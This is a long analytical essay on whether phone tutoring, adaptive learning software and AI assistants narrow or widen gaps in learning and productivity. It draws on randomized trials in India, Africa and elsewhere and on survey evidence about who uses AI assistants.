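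*Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of weekly phone tutoring with 4,399 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers followed a script that reviewed the latest lesson on national radio. The calls did not change scores in maths or language. About a third of the children who got calls never listened to the radio lessons, and teachers made only 41% to 59% of the planned calls, depending on whether they worked for the government or a private school network.

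Crawfurd and colleagues suggest several reasons why calls worked in some countries and not others. One is that the failed programmes used schoolteachers, while the successful ones used charity staff or university students. The later trials in Nepal and the Philippines are evidence against this explanation, because government teachers there raised scores at least as much as charity staff did.

Another possible reason is that the successful tutors matched their lessons to what each child could already do, while the teachers in Sierra Leone followed a common script. Angrist favours this explanation, and in a summary by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government says, "The approach only works when both pieces are in place," meaning the phone and the targeted teaching. Across the five countries, the effect was larger where tutors matched lessons correctly for more pupils, a share that ranged from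 51% in Nepal to 82% in Uganda. But the length of school closures and the team's experience also differed, so this comparison can't show which factor caused the larger effects.

The trial in Botswana tested matching by sending randomly chosen families problems at their child's own level from the fifth week. Average maths gains were almost identical with and without matching, at 0.08 and 0.07 standard deviations. Matching seemed to help more with place value, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. So the evidence that calls can work is much stronger than the evidence for why they work.

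A scheduled call from a person may matter as much as the content. J-PAL's *Leveraging mobile phones for learning* (2026), a review of thirty studies for which Angrist was one of two academic leads, concludes that texts in poorer countries are cheap but rarely enough by themselves. Learners who get stuck at home with nobody to prompt them can ignore even well-designed material. In a follow-up in Botswana, adding recorded WhatsApp video lessons to the calls brought no further gain, but inviting parents to help lead the calls did. An AI assistant can adjust to a pupil's level as these tutors did, but the pupil usually has to start the conversation.

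Texts to parents about their child's progress work better in richer countries, where schools keep reliable records and parents know how to act on the messages. Many poorer families don't have these skills and services.

### Cost, control and literacy

Phones helped poorer people most when they supplied the main thing those people lacked, and when users already had whatever else they needed or the programme provided it. The most common obstacles were cost, lack of control over the phone and low literacy.

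In the World Economic Forum's *How mobile phones are closing the gender gap in Tanzania* (2015), Roessler gives cost as the main reason Tanzanian women don't have phones. On average, the Indian farmers were willing to pay less for advice than it cost to provide, so a service that charged its full cost would lose many of them, probably starting with the poorest. The tutoring programmes avoided this problem by paying for the calls.

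Even so, they could help only children whose families had a phone and answered it. In Botswana the team started with 7,550 phone numbers, and 3,000 families couldn't be reached, weren't interested or didn't consent. Across low-income countries, just over 70% of households have access to a mobile phone, and those without one are likely to be among the poorest.

Women may also lack control of a phone their household owns. Poor rural families in Tanzania often share one phone, and Roessler describes men as "phone gatekeepers" who decide whether a woman needs her own. The team's next trial addressed this problem among 1,500 married women in Malawi who had no phone. It compared a cash payment with a smartphone and training, which some women received alone and others with their husbands.

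*Closing the Mobile Gender Gap*, by Roessler, Bhattacharya and colleagues, reports the results three years later. Giving a woman a smartphone and training her alone improved her digital skills and use of mobile money more than cash or training as a couple did. It also narrowed the gap between wife and husband more. So a free phone may do less for a woman if the programme treats it as the couple's joint property.

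Text messages don't help people who can't read them. In the five-country trials, texts alone had no measurable effect on children whose caregivers had the least schooling, though the estimate is too imprecise to show that these children benefited less than others. Spoken advice and live calls avoid this problem.

Aker, Ksoll and Lybbert (2012), in *Can Mobile Phones Improve Learning?*, studied adult literacy classes in 113 villages in Niger, where every student was illiterate at the start. A lottery chose 58 villages in which students also learned to use a simple phone, with one handset for every five people. The phone lessons replaced a weekly review class, so these students got no extra teaching time. They scored 0.19 to 0.26 SD higher than students in the standard classes, and their advantage in maths was still there seven months after classes ended. In a 2011 draft, Aker and colleagues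 found no strong differences by region, gender or age, and attributed the gain mainly to motivation, since people who can write a text message have a reason to practise.

Aker and Ksoll (2020) report in *Can ABC lead to sustained 123?* that two years after the programme, students from the phone villages still read better than those from the comparison villages. Women and younger students were also better at decoding numbers. Aker and Ksoll attribute this partly to more active use of phones in the phone villages. Both groups of villages had the same eight months of classes, five days a week for three hours a day. The trial therefore shows what a phone adds to a teacher, and can't show what it would have done for these students without one.

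## Educational software that adapts to each pupil

Phone tutoring raised maths scores in several countries, but it is unclear from the trials how much of the gain came from matching the lesson to the child. Adaptive software does this matching automatically for every pupil at once. Free laptops left school results unchanged, but supervised lessons on adaptive software have raised scores. Weak pupils gained about as much as strong ones, so this doesn't by itself close the gap.

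### How the software finds a pupil's level

The program with the most detailed evidence is Mindspark, which the Indian company Educational Initiatives developed for maths and languages. De Barros and Ganimian describe how it works in *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?* A pupil takes a short test at first login. The questions get harder or easier until the pupil gets some right and some wrong, and the program records that level as a school grade. It then sets exercises at that level, even if the pupil is in a class several grades higher.

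After that, right answers bring harder exercises, and wrong ones bring easier or remedial ones. A sixth-grader who struggles with fractions can end up practising basic number sense, which schools teach years earlier. The program also compares the pupil's mistakes with patterns in millions of earlier answers to identify what the pupil has misunderstood, since two pupils at the same level may need different explanations.

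A teacher giving one lesson to a whole class can't adapt it to each pupil. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2016), in *Disrupting Education?*, used Mindspark's test on pupils in Delhi and found the average sixth-grader about 2.5 grades behind in maths and the average ninth-grader about 4.5 behind. Pupils in the same grade typically spanned five or six grade levels. Indian schools have promoted children regardless of what they had learned, so many sat through lessons far above their level. Teachers may not notice how large the gap is. De Barros and Ganimian cite a study in Maharashtra in which 84% of teachers overestimated their pupils' maths skills.

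Schools can also match lessons to pupils without computers by grouping children by what they can do, an approach known as "teaching at the right level". It works when teachers carry it out as intended, but many are reluctant because they have a syllabus to finish. An early computer version in Gujarat avoided that problem. Fourth-graders spent two hours a week sharing a computer to answer maths questions that adjusted to their ability, and they scored 0.47 standard deviations higher after two years.

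### Gains in Delhi and Rajasthan

In 2015 Muralidharan and colleagues recruited 619 pupils, nearly all in grades 6 to 9, from five public schools in Delhi. A lottery gave 314 of them vouchers to attend after-school Mindspark centres for free. The centres ran 90-minute sessions six days a week. Pupils spent half the time on the software and half in a group of about 15 with an assistant who helped with homework. After 4.5 months, the lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher in maths and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than the other pupils, according to the version of the study published in 2019. They had made more than twice as much progress, although they attended only 58% of the sessions on average.

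Pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so the gain could have come from the extra study time. Muralidharan and colleagues address this by citing another trial in Delhi, which ran at the same time. The charity Pratham gave pupils of similar age even more after-school tutoring, in groups and at grade level, and their scores didn't improve. Comparing two separate trials is weaker evidence than a lottery, but it suggests that more hours of the usual teaching would have achieved little.

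The centres normally charged about $3 a month, and all three closed soon after the trial because too few parents would pay. Schools were the obvious way to reach these children, so Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested Mindspark during the school day in Rajasthan. A lottery picked 40 of 80 public schools, with about 6,500 pupils in grades 1 to 8. Each chosen school got a computer lab and a locally hired assistant, who kept the machines running and helped pupils log in but didn't teach. Pupils spent three periods a week on maths and three on Hindi in the lab, which replaced about a quarter of the usual lessons in those subjects in primary grades and up to half in middle school.

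After 18 months, pupils in these schools scored 0.22 SD higher in maths and 0.20 SD higher in Hindi than pupils in the comparison schools, who had gained 0.47 and 0.31 SD over the same period. The software therefore increased learning gains by roughly half in maths and two-thirds in Hindi. Few large education trials in poorer countries have found bigger effects.

Some of the gains may also reflect extra time on maths and Hindi, although they were nearly identical in classes where the total time on these subjects hadn't changed. Middle schools made up for part of the lost lessons by taking periods from other subjects, which gave their pupils about 25% more maths and Hindi overall.

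The school version also cost much less, at about $37 to $41 per pupil a year in the first two years, compared with $180 in Delhi. According to J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*, Mindspark was running in more than 2,200 government schools by 2024–25.

### Equal gains and a growing gap

In both trials, pupils gained about the same number of points from the software whatever their starting score, but weaker pupils would have learned less without it. In Delhi, the bottom third of the comparison group made no measurable progress over the 4.5 months, while the top third did. In Rajasthan's comparison schools, too, pupils with higher starting scores learned faster. Weak pupils therefore gained much more from the software relative to their normal progress, which is what the researchers mean by a greater relative gain.

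Equal gains from the software leave the absolute gap unchanged, so weaker pupils don't catch up, and ordinary lessons still widen the gap. If a term of lessons adds 0.6 SD to a strong pupil's score and nothing to a weak pupil's, the gap between them grows by 0.6 SD with or without the software.

In Rajasthan, the Hindi gains after 18 months looked larger among weaker pupils, but the evidence for that difference is limited, and there was nothing similar in maths.

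The gap between pupils and the syllabus did shrink. On Mindspark's own tests, pupils in the program moved up 1.7 grade levels in maths and 2.1 in Hindi over about two school years, close to the pace the curriculum expects. These figures cover only pupils who used the software and took both tests, so there is no comparison group.

### No gain on most school exams

These gains come from tests that the researchers designed, with questions from very easy to grade level. But on school exams, pupils in Delhi did no better in maths, though their Hindi marks rose by 0.19 SD. In Rajasthan, exam marks did not change significantly in either subject in grade 5 or grade 8, the two grades with common exams, and the estimates were slightly negative.

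This is probably because the software taught material the exams didn't cover. In Rajasthan's second year, more than 97% of the maths questions eighth-graders saw were below grade level. A child who moves from third-grade to fourth-grade maths has learned a lot but still can't do an eighth-grade paper. Delhi's pupils were less far behind in Hindi, so more of their practice was at grade level and helped them in the exam. Rajasthan's pupils also had fewer ordinary lessons to prepare them, so it is mildly encouraging that their results weren't clearly worse.

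A program can widen the gap in exam marks even if all pupils learn the same amount from it. In Delhi, the program raised school exam marks for pupils who started in the top third, but not for the rest. Muralidharan and Singh found no such difference in Rajasthan. But where schools or employers select by exam results, weaker pupils' progress may not help them get selected until they are close to grade level.

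### Someone in the room

The lab assistants were the largest running cost in Rajasthan. The software would cost about $2 per pupil a year, under a price cap the company promised for government schools. In the third year the program tried to save money by sharing each assistant among three or four schools, and pupils' time on Mindspark fell to about half its earlier level. The organizers saw this in the usage records and worked with the schools to fix it. Use recovered within about four months, but the total for the year was still around 15% lower.

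The estimated yearly gain fell too, from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in maths and from 0.12 to 0.07 SD in Hindi. The lottery doesn't directly support these figures, and the decline is small enough to be due to chance. Muralidharan and Singh also found that the gain per hour on the platform stayed about the same, which suggests that pupils learned less because they used the software less. More motivated pupils may use it more and learn more anyway, though the adjustment for earlier scores should remove some of this bias.

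A trial in Uttar Pradesh tested the value of supervision directly. The state's government boarding schools already had Khan Academy, a free online library of lessons and exercises, along with training for teachers and a target for weekly use. Yet in one school year only 44% of registered pupils opened it at all. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, left the software in all 83 schools in their trial and randomly chose 28 to receive an assistant whose only job was to get pupils to use it. The assistants scheduled two sessions a week, followed up on internet faults, set exercises and kept pupils off games.

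Pupils in those schools practised for 47.4 minutes a week, compared with 7.2 minutes elsewhere, and after 31 weeks they scored 0.44 SD higher in maths. That estimate leaves out six schools with suspected cheating on the first test, four of which had also dropped out of the program. With them included, the gain is 0.33 SD, which is still large. More than 40% of enrolled pupils missed the final test, at similar rates in both groups. One of the three researchers works for Khan Academy.

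This is about as close as school software comes to a test of equal access, because every school had the same program for free. In most of the schools, pupils barely used it.

Supervision didn't narrow the gap among the pupils who had it, either. The top third gained 0.52 SD, the middle third 0.41 and the bottom third 0.38, though these differences could be due to chance.

EducationWorld reports another recent success, a trial that the economist Michael Kremer led in Andhra Pradesh with 14,000 pupils in 120 schools. Pupils who used adaptive software learned about 2.3 times as much as those who didn't. Field staff also supported those schools, according to Oreopoulos and colleagues.

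### How much the matching adds

Mindspark combines many features, including good questions, quick feedback and extra practice, and the trials in Delhi and Rajasthan can't show which of them mattered. De Barros and Ganimian tried to isolate the effect of matching exercises to each pupil's level. They gave Mindspark's maths program to 1,528 pupils in 15 selective public schools in Rajasthan, and randomly assigned them to get either exercises at their own level or only exercises for their enrolled grade.

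After nine months the matched group was ahead by 0.05 SD on average, which could easily be chance. But among pupils who started in the bottom quarter, matching added 0.22 SD. So in this trial the feature narrowed the gap in the way the substitution argument predicts. Presumably the ordinary version's grade-level exercises were good enough for stronger pupils but not for the weakest.

I would like to lean on this result more than its details allow.

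The result holds up only weakly after correcting for testing several groups, and 29% of the pupils missed the final test. The typical pupil also used the software for only 329 minutes in nine months, or about eight minutes a week, roughly as much as unsupervised pupils in Uttar Pradesh. The trial may therefore understate what matching can do with regular use.

More time on educational software doesn't always mean more learning. In *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning*, Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues (2022) studied about 6,000 third-graders in 343 Russian schools. The software followed the national curriculum and replaced some or all of the pupils' paper homework, so total homework time stayed the same. A lottery assigned classes to use the software for 20 to 25 minutes a week in each subject, for twice that long, or not at all.

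The smaller dose raised maths scores by about 0.11 SD and the double dose by 0.10 SD. In language, the smaller dose produced a weak gain of 0.06 SD and the double dose produced none. Pupils on the smaller dose also became more interested in both subjects, while the double dose had no clear effect. The most likely way to reconcile these results with the Indian trials is that going from almost no practice to a regular routine helps a lot, but beyond some point the software displaces other work that is just as useful.

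In Russia, pupils who started above and below the median gained about equally, though there were some signs that the lowest scorers gained less in maths. Russia spent less than half as much per pupil as the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but its class sizes and enrolment are similar. The trial is therefore a useful check on whether the Indian pattern holds where schools work better.

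Evidence on the average effect is less encouraging in rich countries. Muralidharan and colleagues list a large American evaluation from 2007 in which reading and maths products, most of which created an individual path for each pupil, had no effect on scores. A smaller American trial of a program that made pupils repeat a lesson until they passed found a gain of 0.17 SD in maths. These averages don't show whether weak or strong pupils gained more.

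### When software replaces a lesson

Programs that add computer time after school have usually raised scores. Programs that use lesson time instead have a much worse record, though Rajasthan is an exception. In Brazil, replacing one weekly maths lesson with Khan Academy had no significant effect. Muralidharan and Singh also cite de Barros's 2023 evaluation of a technology-based program in India that lowered scores.

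The best-known failure was in Gujarat, where a charity's schools pulled children out of class for computer lessons. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe very large losses, while the review in *Disrupting Education?* lists no effect. De Barros and Ganimian note that the same software had produced good gains in Gujarat's public schools. The charity's schools were well run, so their pupils gave up better lessons to use it.

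The same reasoning explains why the swap could work in Rajasthan, where weak pupils were learning little from lessons pitched several grades above them and so had little to lose. In a good school, or for a pupil who is keeping up, an hour of software has to teach more than an hour of useful teaching. The teacher's role also matters. In Pakistan, a program of video lessons raised scores when it trained and involved teachers, and lowered scores when it left them out.

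## Who uses an AI assistant when everyone can have one

Free maths software in Uttar Pradesh went largely unused until schools had someone to supervise the pupils. AI assistants are easier to reach, since anyone with a phone and a connection can open one, but something similar seems to happen with them. Not everyone can get the best systems, though any given level of ability becomes cheap within a few years. A more serious problem is that the people with most to gain may not use an assistant. Gaps between groups in trying one have shrunk quickly, but gaps in heavy use and in use at work remain large.

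### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides access to AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. The same division fits assistants.

An AI assistant is available to a person if the company offers it in their country, the law allows it, and they have a device and a connection. Sharp and colleagues call this "structural availability" and distinguish it from accessibility, which is whether the person can afford the tool, knows how to operate it and finds that it works in their language. An assistant can be available in a country where many people can't read its answers. Turning a model that answers questions into an agent that gets things done also requires extra software to connect it to email, databases or payment systems, and setting that up still takes skill.

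Quality covers how well the system reasons, how fast and reliable it is, how it tends to behave, and which outside tools it can use. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool use to matter most for inequality, because an agent without tools can only advise. People can gain one without the other. Cheaper models may spread good reasoning widely while banks and software platforms still decide whose agents can connect to them.

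Quantity is how many agents a person can run. Several agents can try different approaches to a problem at once, which helps most on hard tasks. The benefit shrinks quickly when the agents are alike, because they mostly repeat one another. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents to directing a workforce, and argue that agents therefore give a different kind of advantage than a better computer does.

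### Two people with the same app

In late October 2026, ChatGPT sends a free user's question to a small model called GPT-6 Luna. A user paying $200 a month gets GPT-6 Sol, with the larger GPT-6 Astra available for harder problems, and can have several agents work on parts of one task in parallel (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). The table combines the release notes with OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and the prices listed by Morph, a company that sells AI coding tools.

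| Plan | Price per month | Model in ordinary chat | What the plan adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | Longer memory, more data analysis |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | Agents for office work and coding, within five-hour and weekly limits |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra as an option | Several agents in parallel, no five-hour limit |

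OpenAI's prices for developers give a rough idea of how much its models differ in running costs. A million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) of output cost $0.50 from Luna, $10 from Sol and $50 from Astra. Astra costs a hundred times as much as Luna but isn't necessarily a hundred times as useful, and the two may be equally useful for writing a letter to a landlord.

According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, the $20 plan also buys faster responses, priority at busy times and higher limits than the free plan. People who use agents heavily still reach those limits. Morph reports that a Plus subscriber can send between 5 and 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or between 350 and 3,000 to Luna. The ranges are wide because OpenAI counts the work done, so one long task can use as much of the limit as dozens of short questions. The $20 fee is 5% of a $400 monthly income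 but 0.25% of an $8,000 one.

### Cheaper every year, and still unequal

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score with AI on five tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering 75% of the questions correctly on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, an earlier model in the small, cheap line that free users now get.

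If that rate held, AI work that costs $200 today would cost about $15 in a year. But costs fall fastest just after a capability first appears, by around 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found 24.5-fold on one maths test and 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Unlike a test question with one answer to check, a finished report also needs retries and somebody to read it, and the cost of a reader's time isn't falling 13-fold a year.

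*The Price of Progress* also reports that running the most advanced models has become more expensive even as older levels of ability get cheaper, so falling prices don't produce equal access at the frontier. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, while a $20 monthly subscription works out to about 67 cents a day. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since OpenAI doesn't pay itself list prices and a subscriber who uses the whole allowance may well get more than $20 worth, but no plausible correction would bring the two figures close together.

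By a rough calculation, the delay might be three to five years. Spending $2,400 a day comes to about $50,000 over a month of 21 working days. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the same amount and quality of work would cost $20 in about three years. If they fall 4.7-fold a year, it would take about five. By then OpenAI's researchers will presumably be using something better.

How much a delay of several years matters depends on the task. Sharp and colleagues suggest that a "good-enough" tier may be enough for most everyday purposes, and a pupil who needs help with fractions loses little by having last year's model. The delay matters much more when people's agents compete with each other. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when agents of different ability negotiate, the weaker one predictably does worse. A cheaper agent that improves every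 year still loses if the other side's agent is always ahead. The same paper predicts that agents will reduce another inequality, the power that large online platforms hold over their users.

### Who uses assistants, and for what

Among 10,087 US adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center, people with higher incomes and more education understood AI better and used it more often, and education was the strongest predictor. InternetUA's *Багаті забирають більше від ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes this analysis, led by Sai Wang of Hong Kong Baptist University. Understanding depended less on using AI directly than on being well informed in general, which is discouraging if we hope people will learn by doing. The data can't show that education itself causes use, because graduates also tend to have jobs that give them more to ask about.

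Many more people have tried AI at work than use it regularly. Gallup found that half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest picture of who uses one assistant, based on OpenAI's own records. By July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Nearly half of adults' messages came from people under 26. The share of users with typically female names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by the middle of 2025, and growth was fastest in lower-income countries. Sharp and colleagues credit the conversational interface for some of that growth, since earlier AI tools required more technical skill. But in July 2026 a UN panel warned that adoption was growing unevenly across the world, according to the Irish Examiner's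 *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to paid work. Work use was more common among educated people in well-paid professions, and writing was the most common work request. So even if higher and lower earners are equally likely to use an assistant, the uses most likely to affect income can stay concentrated among people who already earn more.

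### Access handed out equally

Surveys of the public group together people who can't get an assistant and people who don't want one. Employers who give everybody the same tool provide a cleaner comparison. Acar, Gai, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, studied a technology company that had made an AI coding assistant available for free to 28,698 software engineers. A year later, only 41% had tried it. The figure was 31% among women and 39% among engineers aged 40 or over.

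Otis, Delecourt, Cranney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about gender in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*. Across 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people, they found that women used generative AI less than men in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. The gap remained in new data they collected where access had become easier. Chatterji and colleagues' finding that women have caught up among ChatGPT's users doesn't necessarily contradict this, because most ChatGPT messages are personal and many of the 18 studies concern work or education.

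People who use AI assistants vary widely in how much they use them. AI Native Landscape's *The 6x Gap* summarizes a December 2025 report by OpenAI on 9,000 workers in about 100 organizations. The heaviest users sent six times as many messages as the median worker in the same organizations. They reported saving more than ten hours a week, while the median worker reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, or about three to five hours a week. If these estimates are accurate, the gap in time saved is much smaller than the gap in messages. Use also differs between firms. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 21% of weekly users at the most advanced firms use plugins, which connect the assistant to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. OpenAI sells these products, so it has an interest in telling firms that they are behind.

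Most national programmes that offer free AI tools are designed in ways that make it easier to measure uptake than effects on outcomes. Estonia announced AI Leap, a programme to give AI tools to about 20,000 tenth- and eleventh-graders from September 2025 and to train their teachers. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India its Go plan free for a year. Neither programme chose its recipients by lot, and nor did Malta's. In India and Malta, the people who sign up are probably keener to use AI than those who don't, and in Estonia whole year groups got the tools at about the same time. If exam results or earnings rose afterwards, it would be hard to tell how much the assistant had contributed.

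The first free years of India's programme were due to end in November 2026, and the share of users who then pay may still give OpenAI a useful measure of demand. But a person on a low income can value an assistant highly and still cancel because of the price.

To separate access from use, a trial would randomly give some people a free subscription, some training, some both and some neither, then test all four groups with and without the assistant. The supervision trial in Uttar Pradesh is close to this for school software, and supervision made a large difference to use. Information alone appears to have much less effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed about 18,000 Danish workers and told some of them what experts thought ChatGPT could do for their job. This changed workers' beliefs but hardly changed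 their use of ChatGPT.

### Why use differs when the price doesn't

Whether people use an AI assistant depends partly on awareness. In an example from Wang's team, a jobseeker who knows that companies use AI to screen applications can adapt a CV to it. Someone who doesn't know this may never think to ask an assistant for help. People also need some idea of what a good result looks like to know what to ask for.

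People who can't check an answer have good reason to avoid a tool that is sometimes wrong, and they are often the people a correct answer would help most. Someone who gets one confident but wrong answer about a benefit claim may sensibly stop using the assistant.

The evidence for stigma is stronger. Acar and colleagues showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, 13% lower if the author was a woman and 6% lower if the author was a man. If colleagues react this way, a woman may have good reason to avoid AI at work.

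Workplace rules also affect who uses an AI assistant. Danish workers often named employer restrictions and a need for training as obstacles. A firm can pay for the best plan and still switch parts of it off. According to OpenAI's release notes, dots, its always-on agents, were off by default for large companies when they launched in September 2026. At launch, individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK couldn't get them, even on the $500 plan.

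Some schools have done more than others to organize the use of AI. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Inequity Is Developing in Schools* (2026) reports on a survey by the economists Christopher Campos and John Singleton. In June 2023, about 20% of US principals said teachers at their school used generative AI, and two years later 90% did. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 58% of principals had no written AI policy and 76% had no contract for AI tutoring. Campos and Singleton combined seven measures, including policy and teacher training, into an index. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils scored lower, whether the researchers measured disadvantage by lunch subsidies, test scores or neighbourhood income.

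Only about 1,200 principals answered, from more than 70,000 schools invited. Campos and Singleton weighted the answers to match US schools as a whole, and randomly varied the payment for taking part to check whether reluctant principals answered differently from eager ones. The index measures how a school has organized its use of AI. It can't show whether pupils learn more, or whether having no policy is worse than having a bad one.

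The size of the school district explained about a third of the gap between disadvantaged schools and others, presumably because a large district can write one policy and run one training course for all its schools. Schools where the principal believed that AI improves learning scored highest, but principals' beliefs didn't explain why disadvantaged schools lagged. Persuading individual principals would therefore probably raise scores everywhere without changing the gap.

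Language limits use in ways that prices don't reflect. When OpenAI added new voices in October 2026, it listed options for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish. It also warns that the quality of transcripts of uploaded audio may vary across languages. Weak support for a local language matters most to people who can't read, because they depend on speech.

Some jobs give workers little to ask an assistant about. A lawyer can have it summarize a contract, while a cleaner or a roofer has few tasks that involve text. This gap may not be a problem to fix, and the same may be true of non-use by people who have considered the tool and decided against it, a group Sharp and colleagues mention. But an assistant can't equalize earnings between occupations if it is mainly useful in the better-paid ones.

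### Do the gaps close as the technology matures?

Defenders of the equalizing argument can reply that early users of any technology are richer, younger and better educated, and that others catch up, as they did with mobile phones. The change in ChatGPT's users between 2024 and 2025 fits this pattern, as does the jump from 20% to 90% among US schools. Premium features can spread quickly too. Dots launched for subscribers paying at least $100 a month, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened them to the $20 plan, about nine weeks after launch. Sharp and colleagues expect specialized skill to matter less as people become able to delegate complex work in ordinary language.

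Gaps have narrowed mostly in whether people use an assistant at all. It is much less clear that they are narrowing in how much people use it or what they use it for, and those differences probably matter more for pay. More than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point in a week, a kind of use that barely existed when most surveys of the "AI divide" began. Each new capability gives the best-resourced users another early lead, though it may be short. People with few alternatives may also come to rely on whatever tier they can afford, and Sharp and colleagues point out that they would then suffer most when the service is poor or goes down.

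## Trials in which AI assistants narrowed gaps in performance

In most of the early trials of AI assistants, weaker users gained more than stronger ones, so gaps in performance narrowed. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Argentina, where an assistant closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated adults on a business problem (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*). Some trials have found the opposite, and in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* the economist Alex Imas calls the evidence from individual studies mixed.

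### What substitution means

An assistant substitutes for a skill on a given task when the skill makes less difference to the result with the assistant than without it. Testing this takes four averages. S₀ and W₀ are the scores of stronger and weaker people without the assistant, and S₁ and W₁ are the scores of similar people with it. The assistant substitutes for the skill if

(S₁ − S₀) − (W₁ − W₀) < 0,

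which means that the stronger group gains fewer points than the weaker one. The left-hand side is also the change in the absolute gap, so the gap narrows by exactly that amount. If the left-hand side is above zero, skill and tool are complements.

Substitution can narrow a gap even if the stronger group gains nothing. Suppose that people hand over three quarters of a task to the assistant, and that their score is a weighted average of what they and the assistant would each have scored alone. Two people who would score 80 and 40 alone work with an assistant that would score 90. They get 87.5 and 77.5, so the gap falls from 40 to 10. With an assistant that would score only 70, they get 72.5 and 62.5. The gap is again 10, but the stronger person does worse than without help. In this model, the gap shrinks in proportion to the share of the work handed over, whatever the assistant's quality, but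 the stronger person gains only if the assistant would outscore them alone.

### Early trials: writers, consultants, support agents and programmers

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 444 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each wrote two pieces typical of their job, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two, a random half signed up for ChatGPT and the rest for unrelated software. On the second piece, the ChatGPT group took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the other group, and their grades were 0.45 SD higher.

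With ChatGPT, people with low grades on the first piece got better grades and worked faster, while people with high grades kept their grades and worked faster. In the comparison group, someone who had scored one point higher on the first piece scored 0.49 points higher on the second. With ChatGPT, the difference was 0.25 points. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference between the groups, since it affects both equally. The final version of the study covers 453 people, and Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023) reprints its abstract. Two weeks after the experiment, people who had tried ChatGPT during it were twice as likely as the others to report using ChatGPT in their jobs.

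Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting. About half did up to 18 tasks on launching a new shoe. Graders gave an average of 4.4 out of 10 to those working alone, 5.7 to those with GPT-4 and 5.9 to those who also had the guide. The consultants with GPT-4 also finished 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster.

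All the consultants had done a similar task without AI beforehand. The half who did worse on it later improved by about 43% with GPT-4, and the better half by 17%. These figures compare consultants with their own earlier scores, so regression to the mean probably exaggerates the difference, as a reader of Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, pointed out. The use of percentages is less of a problem, because the weaker half would have gained fewer points only if they had started at less than 40% of the stronger half's score, which is implausible at a firm that accepts about 1% of applicants.

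*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company, where an AI tool read their chats with customers and suggested replies they could edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The company introduced the tool in stages and did not assign it randomly, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it comes from months of real work.

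Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. According to Cruces and colleagues, an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks developers completed by 26% on average, with larger effects among the less experienced.

Later models have far surpassed the ones in these trials. The customer-support tool used a model from the GPT-3 family, the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and free users of ChatGPT now get a much more capable model than either. The trials are still useful as history because the same pattern appeared in four kinds of work, but the size of the effects is weak evidence about current assistants.

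### An education gap in Argentina

These four trials compared people within a narrow range of jobs. Employers hire partly for ability, so people differ less inside a firm than in the population. Even the weaker consultants had degrees from leading universities. Cruces and colleagues recruited people outside firms to measure a gap that hiring had not already narrowed.

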